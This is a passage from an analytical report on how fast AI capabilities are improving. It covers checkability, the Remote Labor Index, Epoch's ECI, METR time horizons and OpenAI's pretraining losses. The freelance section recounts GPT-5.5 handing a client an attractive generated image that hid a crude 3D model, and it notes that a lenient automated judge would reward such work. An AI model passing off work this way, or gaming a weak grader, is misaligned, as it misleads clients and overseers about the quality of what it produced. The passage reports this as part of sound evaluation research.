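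The same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was to put a very long proof into a form that a computer could check. Together, these results are the best evidence that an ability can improve quickly without a large market of its own.

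A defender of the market explanation can reply that companies have commercial reasons to work on mathematics. Solving a famous problem brings publicity, which attracts customers, investors and researchers. Mathematics is also useful training material, because a model that learns to reason through long proofs may get better at programming or finance, which customers pay for. Anthropic listed the Fermat result in a product announcement, next to software migrations for its own engineers and the design of working electronic devices.

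This reply is plausible and fits Google's support for AlphaGo, but it doesn't explain why companies chose mathematics. A model that wrote a great novel would also bring plenty of publicity, and history or law could also provide training in careful argument. The main difference is that a computer can check answers in mathematics. So even if companies pursue mathematics for money, checkability probably helps explain both why they chose it and why the effort succeeded.

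The reply also makes the market explanation harder to test. If publicity and training value count as demand, almost any ability that improves will turn out to have had a market. A defender would need to estimate that indirect value before the ability improved.

### Freelance work without an automatic marker

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them past work by people on the freelance site Upwork. The projects include animated videos, floor plans, product designs, data analysis and games. They took a professional a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and succeeds if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

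In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Judges found 46% of the agents' deliverables poor in quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted. One typical failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking requires viewing and interacting with the result.

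The few successes don't fit the checkability explanation well. They included reports and code for interactive charts, but also logos, sound effects and edited audio, and no program can reliably decide whether a client will like a logo. Image generators can still become good at logos without automatic scoring of each attempt, because they learn from vast collections of existing pictures. Checkability should therefore matter most for skills that models acquire through reinforcement learning, and less for those they can learn by imitating plentiful examples.

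By the summer of 2026, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rise came partly from better models, but the testers also gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. That was well ahead of the scores it listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, which were both about 21%.

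Such a fast rise suggests that an ability can improve quickly without a reliable automatic marker. The Center for AI Safety had tried to build one. Its automated judge matched human judges on the older models used to calibrate it, but accepted far too much work from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted everything that people did, about two thirds of the work it passed was unacceptable. A developer who used this judge for reinforcement learning would often reward bad work.

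One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how that could go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch the trick, a judge would have had to inspect the 3D model in the right software, something AI agents still did badly.

But the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the AI critic improved the agents' work, so imperfect checking can help even if it can't replace a client's verdict. As models get better at using professional software, they should also get better at checking work done with it. Freelance projects may therefore become easier to check, which would reduce the contrast with programming. Programming skills may also have carried over to freelance work, since an agent can produce charts, websites and some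 3D models by writing code.

### Work that nobody can judge quickly

Some work takes months or years to judge. Managers find out slowly whether they hired the right person or entered the right market, and luck affects the outcome. Companies would pay a great deal for better decisions of this kind, but it is hard to check whether a decision was good. Other judgments, such as which obscure historical question deserves a decade of study, are also hard to check, and there is no market for them.

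If checkability matters a lot, AI should improve slowly at work that is hard to check. The evidence is thin because such work is also hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, team management and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Even a score of 100% on their benchmark would therefore be little evidence of ability in these jobs. METR's judgment tasks are a rare attempt to measure this kind of ability. With so few measurements, it can be hard to tell whether AI is improving slowly at this work or its progress is just not being measured.

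### How far four cases can go

Models have improved at mathematics without many customers paying for that ability, and at freelance work without a cheap and reliable automatic marker, so neither condition is necessary for improvement. Both can still matter, because demand affects how much effort companies put into an ability, and checkability affects how much improvement they get for that effort. If so, programming benefits from both high demand and easy checking.

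Four cases can't show which factor matters more. There is no common scale for comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with another 93 acceptable freelance projects. People also chose these cases after seeing where AI had done well, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits. The amount of training data is another possible cause, since the internet has far more public code and mathematics than professional 3D models or records of business decisions.

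A fairer test would use many kinds of work and one scoring method. The Remote Labor Index already covers 23 categories of freelance work. Researchers could rate each category by how large its market is, how easily its work can be checked automatically and how much public data exists for it, then see which rating best predicts the next year's gains. They would have to publish the ratings before the new scores came out. They would also need a larger benchmark, because the index has only 240 projects, about ten per category, which is too few to detect anything but large differences.

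## Are AI systems improving faster on tests?

A benchmark is usually informative for only a few years, because almost every model fails it at first and the best models soon get nearly everything right. To find out whether progress has sped up over a longer period, analysts have to combine tests of very different difficulty into one scale. The two best-known attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a test's difficulty from the models' results, and METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it.

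### How the ECI combines tests

The ECI borrows a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ. Each item *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a discrimination *a*ⱼ, which sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model answers the item correctly is:

σ(*a*ⱼ × (*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses the model's score on it in place of that probability.

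Suppose an easier test has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a harder one has *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

| Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A one-unit gain in ability can raise a score by 38 percentage points on one test but only 3 on another, so raw scores on a single benchmark are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

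The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model scored 73% on the easier test and a new one scored 88% on the harder test, turning the formula around gives each model's ability:

*θ* = *b* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*a*

The old model comes out at 1 and the new one at 4. But this comparison only works if some other models took both tests, because their results are needed to work out how much harder the second test is.

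The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if an analyst adds 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two indices built with the formula above. One index combines competition mathematics problems with FrontierMath, a much harder set. The other comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

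The table lists the eight trends fitted to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the measure, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

| Trend | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | The pace is constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | The new models brought a jump, a new pace or both |
| Broken line | A straight line that may bend | The pace changed on some date |
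| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The measure becomes infinite on a certain date |

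The analysts judged the curves by their predictions because a flexible curve almost always fits old data better than a straight line, even if the pace never changed. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to data from models released up to June 2024, then measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. They repeated this test, adding one data point each time, until the data ran out.

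The analysts also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster. One version used every record-breaking model, while another drew lines between the records and took one value per day. The main conclusions held in all four versions. To test the winning curves, the analysts left out single data points or short stretches of days and checked whether another curve would have won.

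Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across all three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that steepened over time also predicted well on individual measures, so the results did not establish whether the pace had risen once or was still rising.

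WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions companies have not recently been training for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect. Still, WeirdML is a programming test, so the speed-up may not even cover all kinds of programming.

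Epoch AI made the reasoning split with hindsight. By April 2026 it had already found the bend in the ECI and knew that reasoning models had arrived at about that time. Testing the curves on later data doesn't correct for this. An analyst in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because nobody had released a reasoning model yet. The split therefore describes what happened well, but its success is weak evidence that the second line will continue.

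### One step up, then a steady pace

Epoch AI updated the comparison using data from 1 September 2026. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

Since reasoning models arrived, the record has risen at a steady rate of about 15 points a year. It went from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in the data beat Fable 5 over the next two months, so by mid-August the record was two points below the trend, which is within the normal scatter of models around the line. Progress on the ECI seems to have accelerated in 2024 and then continued at the new rate.

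The same data suggest that reasoning models don't account for all of the acceleration. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the best model of April 2024, thirteen months later, scored only 1.4 points higher. Non-reasoning models then gained another 10 points in less than eleven months, a rate of 11 points a year. They had therefore sped up too, which the single line Epoch AI drew through their scores doesn't show. However, the early scores are uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from about 121 to 130, so the small gain in the year after its release could partly be due to measurement error.

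The earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in April 2024, with a 90% interval ending on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. This seems to support the same conclusion, but the analysis used two lines that had to meet at the break. If the record jumps in September and then climbs faster, two such lines can fit the jump only by placing the break too early. The April 2026 study allowed for a jump, so it is better suited to this question. Even so, Epoch AI notes that companies also began to use more compute for running models and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. The timing alone can't separate these causes.

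The size of the speed-up also depends on where the slow period begins. The earlier analysis started in December 2021, so its slow period included the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it found a pace of about 8 points a year before the break. The later one started with GPT-4 and found a pace of 6 points a year. The earlier analysis estimated that progress after the break was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as before. It is fairly well established that progress sped up, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

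### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's measure uses human working time in place of the fitted difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, including 66 new short ones, and compared their times with the success rates of AI models. For each model, METR fits this curve:

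chance of success = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.7, a model would succeed at about 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The hours measure how hard the tasks are for people, and the model itself may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes.

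METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. This gives the scale a meaning that ECI points lack, but it requires assuming that tasks which take people equally long are equally hard for AI. The ECI estimates difficulty from AI results, so it can account for a test being harder for AI than it looks.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

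Most of this shortening was visible before November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the previous version of the plot showed a doubling about every four months. The change from four months to 3.6 is small enough that the new tasks alone might explain it. Much like the ECI, the horizon therefore shows one clear speed-up in about 2024 and little evidence of another since. Analysts disagree about whether the faster pace is temporary.

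### How solid are the human times?

Most of the tasks that METR has timed carefully are now too easy to measure the best models. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only from 14 to 31. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 got a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the top and bottom of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cautions against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the longest tasks are scarce and the human times for them are often guesses.

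Faisal reports that the November update added longer tasks, but that most of its human times are estimates as well. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If five experts each spent a 40-hour week on each of 30 tasks, METR would pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts would fail.

Statistical details also start to matter when so few tasks separate the best models. In March METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less. The mistake had slightly exaggerated recent growth, but it can't explain why the doubling time fell by almost half, because a 20% cut equals only about five or six weeks of progress at the current pace.

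The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the human times more broadly in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the people who failed and the tasks with guessed times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

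The doubling time is much sturdier because it depends on the slope of a logarithmic chart. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, so each point on the chart rises by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Only an error whose relative size changes with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind, but METR's published data are not enough to test for it. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. Guesses for the longest tasks could have the opposite effect if people tend to overestimate how long such work takes.

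Even if task times were exact, they would not measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

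Models went through the easy stretch first, so this is unlikely to have produced a false acceleration. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the best horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, doubling about every eight months. It then reached nearly five hours by November 2025, doubling about every four months. Because horizons grew more slowly in the stretch where growth should have been easier, Fithian's correction probably makes the speed-up larger. The November 2025 estimate has a very wide interval, from under 2 hours to 20 hours.

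*How to game the METR plot* objects that once analysts assume success falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length, a model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to set records. This is a fair explanation for why the trend looks exponential, and it resembles Lewis's point that steady gains in the share of tasks solved become exponential gains in hours. But it doesn't explain why the trend got steeper, because for the doubling time to halve, models had to start solving additional tasks about twice as fast.

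### Tests made with the next models in mind

Benchmark developers choose tasks that will be informative soon. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledged that it mostly makes tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within one or two years. This is sensible, because a benchmark that every model failed for a decade would waste effort, but it means that people build tests mainly where they expect progress.

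Both indices could share the resulting error. Lewis suspected that the new benchmarks of 2024 had favored the newest models. A collection of long programming tasks, built at the same time by people with the same expectations, could have the same bias. Neither index measures whether models improved faster at work that nobody had turned into a test. The ECI's formula can correct for a test's difficulty, but not for the choice of which abilities to test. Epoch AI's mathematics index is not an independent check either, because it draws partly on the same archive of results as the ECI.

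METR (2026) used the same collection of 170 tasks until January 2026, and within that period the time horizon went from doubling every eight months to doubling every four. New tests added halfway through therefore can't have caused the speedup. But the collection could still favor what the newer models do best, because METR chose mostly software and research tasks and had chosen them by early 2025, when reasoning models were already out.

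Epoch AI raises the same concern about its own study. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately tried to improve their systems in these areas, where a computer can check the answers. The analysts warn that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much, and say they would like to include more benchmarks from those fields.

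METR's other measurements vary widely between fields. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models process images poorly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not measure how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price was unrelated to how often models succeeded.

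AI systems can improve quickly on tasks where their time horizon is still short. If the horizon for screen-based tasks doubled every four months, as it does for software, being 40 to 100 times shorter would put it about two years behind. Progress on those tasks could also be accelerating just as much. To check, analysts would need comparable results from several years, which most fields outside programming and mathematics lack.

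The same distinction matters for a criticism of the original time-horizon study. *Against the METR graph*, a critique on the AI news site Transformer, argues that METR's main result should have been that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks. Messiness is METR's term for features that make a task more like difficult real work. However, Kwa and colleagues had found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. So the headline horizons probably overstated how useful the models of early 2025 were in real work, but the trend could still have been about right.

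### Work without clear feedback

The November update also included tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, which requires judging what is worth measuring as well as knowing how to measure it. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

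The newest models had improved at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. This rating is slightly at odds with the finding that none of the designs was usable, which shows how coarse such ratings are. The change is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There were also very few of these tasks.

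Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized how researchers evaluate AI, welcomed the new tasks, Newsroom America reports. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work and thought much more research was needed. The results fit the explanation that reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answers, but they don't confirm it, because METR has no earlier series of judgment tasks to show whether progress on them also sped up in 2024.

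OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, then compared internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with METR's trend. According to Faisal, Naam found that the length of task that models complete with 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as long for Google (about 5 hours) and 41 times as long for OpenAI (about 11 hours).

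Naam also found that this gap had roughly tripled since June. Test horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow almost threefold over that period, so the real-world horizon would have hardly moved and the acceleration would exist only on the tests.

That seems too pessimistic. Between the summer and November of 2026, the best score on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index more than doubled. As a model improves, employees also give it harder and vaguer work, so its success rate can stay level while it becomes much more useful. METR's collection avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. A company could settle the matter by saving a few hundred real employee requests from one month and giving them to every later model.

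### One ability or several?

If a single underlying ability determined all test scores, a speed-up in programming and mathematics would be good evidence of a speed-up everywhere. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether there is such an ability, using data from a leaderboard that tests every model in the same way. The data, from 6 July 2026, covered twelve benchmarks. Four imitate paid work or tasks that need many steps, such as serving a bank's customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long texts and following instructions.

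Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could make many scores rise and fall together. The data supported only one factor by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. Even when Zhu extracted three, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared. The four work-related tests did not form a separate factor.

Much of this apparent unity could arise because newer AI models tend to be better at everything, as they have better data, methods and hardware. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies similarly rise together because both grow with age, although neither causes the other. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had set as the threshold.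 The uncertainty was so large that the true drop could have been zero.

Zhu's other test used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks (a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how long it reasons). Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either their average or the three factors. For the four work-related benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. Their advantage was small but statistically clear with the most accurate prediction methods. With a less accurate family of methods, the average predicted better.

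The two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, a second ability has to be strong to count as a separate factor, but a weaker one can still improve predictions a little. A single index such as the ECI is therefore a good summary of how models differ, though it misses some real structure. This makes it useful for ranking models but weaker evidence that progress has sped up in general, because an index built on the assumption of a single ability will show a sudden gain in a few well-tested skills as a gain in overall capability.

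Zhu's results also can't show that abilities the twelve benchmarks don't measure are improving as fast as those they do. None of the twelve tested whether models could decide which research was worth doing or judge a philosophical argument. Models could have made no progress at either since 2023, and the main factor would be the same.

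## Did pretraining stall, and has it recovered?

Test scores began to climb faster in 2024, around the time many people in the industry decided that pretraining had stalled. If they were right, the best evidence that machine learning improves with scale no longer applied to the largest models, and the recent gains depended almost entirely on reinforcement learning.

### The plateau debate

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than earlier models at programming. Two days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever had helped to build AlexNet and to found OpenAI, and had been one of the leading advocates of scaling. Altman answered on social media that "there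 is no wall". At a conference in December, Sutskever argued that pretraining would reach a limit because computing power kept growing but there was only one internet, so developers would run short of new text.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and many users struggled to notice the difference. In April it said it would withdraw the model from its API, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

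All this showed that a bigger training run had produced a poor product. It was much weaker evidence about scaling, because outsiders had not seen the model's loss, and a model can have exactly the loss its scaling law predicts and still disappoint paying customers.

Some researchers never accepted that pretraining had plateaued. Raschka recalls saying throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become "boring", while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed its progress to improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said there were "no walls in sight".

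### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5, which could have settled the argument. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors see where the company stood. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

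OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which none of them had seen in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives approximate losses for three of the models. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), from a Taiwanese newspaper, adds the loss of a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The table's last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability that a model gave to the token that came next.

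| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A newer model, used on open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

Most of the improvement in loss after GPT-4 came very late. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI. That 28.5-point gain is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

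*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o had an ECI score of 127 and o3 had 149. Reinforcement learning on o3 could not affect the loss of its base model. Measuring loss also requires the model to predict each token immediately, so it can't benefit from writing out its working first.

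GPT-4.5 is the exception to the flat stretch. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. The larger run had therefore reduced loss, as scaling laws predict, even while people were citing it as evidence of a plateau. But Epoch AI's figures imply an ECI score of only about 138 for GPT-4.5. Two months later, o3 scored 11 points higher with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. In the spring of 2025, a company choosing between larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning had good reason to use its next chips for reinforcement learning.

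Pretraining can also become more efficient while the loss stays flat. When GPT-4o came out in 2024, OpenAI charged a sixth of GPT-4's original price for input. If the company reached the same loss with a smaller model, it had improved its pretraining and used the gain to cut costs. The record therefore shows that OpenAI stopped releasing models with a lower loss, apart from GPT-4.5, but not that it had lost the ability to improve pretraining or that scaling had stopped working for everyone.

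### The bend in February 2026

METR's analysts fitted two straight lines that meet at a date *T*, and let the data determine the date and both slopes:

before *T*: loss = *L* + 0.022 × (*T* − *t*)

after *T*: loss = *L* − 0.156 × (*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time in years, *L* is the loss at the bend, and *T* falls in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of the fit, so its low loss did not contribute to the bend.

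The multiple of seven is less informative than it looks. The first line falls by only about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Because the line is so nearly flat, small changes in the fit can change the ratio a lot. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. The faster line covers less than ten months, so it falls by about 0.12 at most.

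OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. That is no faster than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 0.08 in a year or less. A long pause followed by a rapid catch-up would produce this pattern.

### Was OpenAI catching up?

If OpenAI paused and then caught up, more computing power is the obvious candidate to explain how it made up several years' progress in a few months. Its stock of chips grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the loss of its new models barely fell. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain the pause, but OpenAI had far more computing power when it returned to large pretraining runs.

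Whether that was enough depends on the scaling law for OpenAI's code. To lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged algorithm, the company would have to multiply its training compute by:

((0.91 − *E*)/(0.76 − *E*))^(1/*α*)

OpenAI has published neither the floor *E* nor the exponent *α*, so the table shows results for several values. A floor of zero is unrealistic, but it gives the smallest possible answer for each exponent.

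| Exponent *α* | Compute needed if the floor is 0 | Compute needed if the floor is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 times | about 1,100 times |
| 0.10 | 6 times | 33 times |
| 0.15 | 3 times | 10 times |

A 17-fold increase in compute would be enough in three of the six cases. It would also have arrived gradually, as new data centers opened, so the growth in chips alone doesn't explain why the loss curve bent so sharply. OpenAI must also have changed how it used its chips.

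The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes that change to OpenAI fixing its problems with large runs, applying its accumulated research and then scaling up quickly with chips it already had. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which gw describes as common knowledge. In about March 2026, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that a new model, code-named Spud, brought together two years of research. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three or four months.

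Brockman had a product to promote, but he made the remark months before OpenAI published its losses, so he wasn't making excuses for them. The amount of progress is plausible too. Patel and Han's gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes over six years work out to about 1.9-fold a year, or 3.5-fold in two years. With 17 times the chips, that would be equivalent to about 60 times the compute, enough for every case in the table except the most demanding. This is only a rough check, because those gains come from small models and OpenAI didn't devote all its chips to pretraining. Some of the research had also presumably already gone into the cheaper models of 2024 and 2025.

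OpenAI might instead have found a much better algorithm in early 2026. We can't rule this out from its published losses without knowing the training compute for each one. If the new models lay on the same curve of loss against compute as the old ones, the extra compute would explain the fall in loss. If they lay well below that curve, better algorithms or data would have to explain part of the fall.

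Even then, the two causes would be hard to separate completely, because some improvements help more at larger scales. A company that stopped scaling up for two years could collect many ideas that looked almost worthless in its small tests, then benefit from all of them in its first big run. That gain would depend on both the ideas and the chips.

AI systems' own help with research is a weaker explanation for the bend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates the recent speed-up from AI labor at about twofold, far short of sevenfold. The timing also fits badly, because researchers test ideas for months before a large run starts. A model that finished pretraining in early 2026 would have relied mostly on work from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were much less useful. AI could have contributed more to the later models.

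The next few models should show whether the fast pace was only a catch-up. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. At the fast pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months. At the long-run average of 0.04 a year, it would take between nine months and a little over a year. A loss below 0.68 by the summer of 2027 would be strong evidence against a simple catch-up, though it would not show what else was driving the progress.

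### Could the measurement be wrong?

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. This makes each loss less certain, but the sample was the same for every model, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect every result. The sample could create a false bend only if it contained code that suited the 2026 models in particular, which is possible because it all came from one company's codebase.

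The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact. He also objects that recent models trained on more code. Replacing novels with programs in the training data would lower a model's loss on code even if the model got no better at anything else. Raschka lists the amount of code in the data among the routine choices that could still produce gains.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this objection. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were closely correlated, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too. OpenAI may have chosen a different mix of data, but the result makes it less likely that the improvement is limited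 to code.

OpenAI used one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another with a larger vocabulary from GPT-4o onwards. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not allow for this change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a loss averaged over fewer of them is higher even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. If the new tokenizer divided the code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old one.

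The 2024 tokenizer change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, making the pause look more complete than it was. But it can't have caused a fall that began in 2026. At most, it exaggerates the contrast between the two lines.

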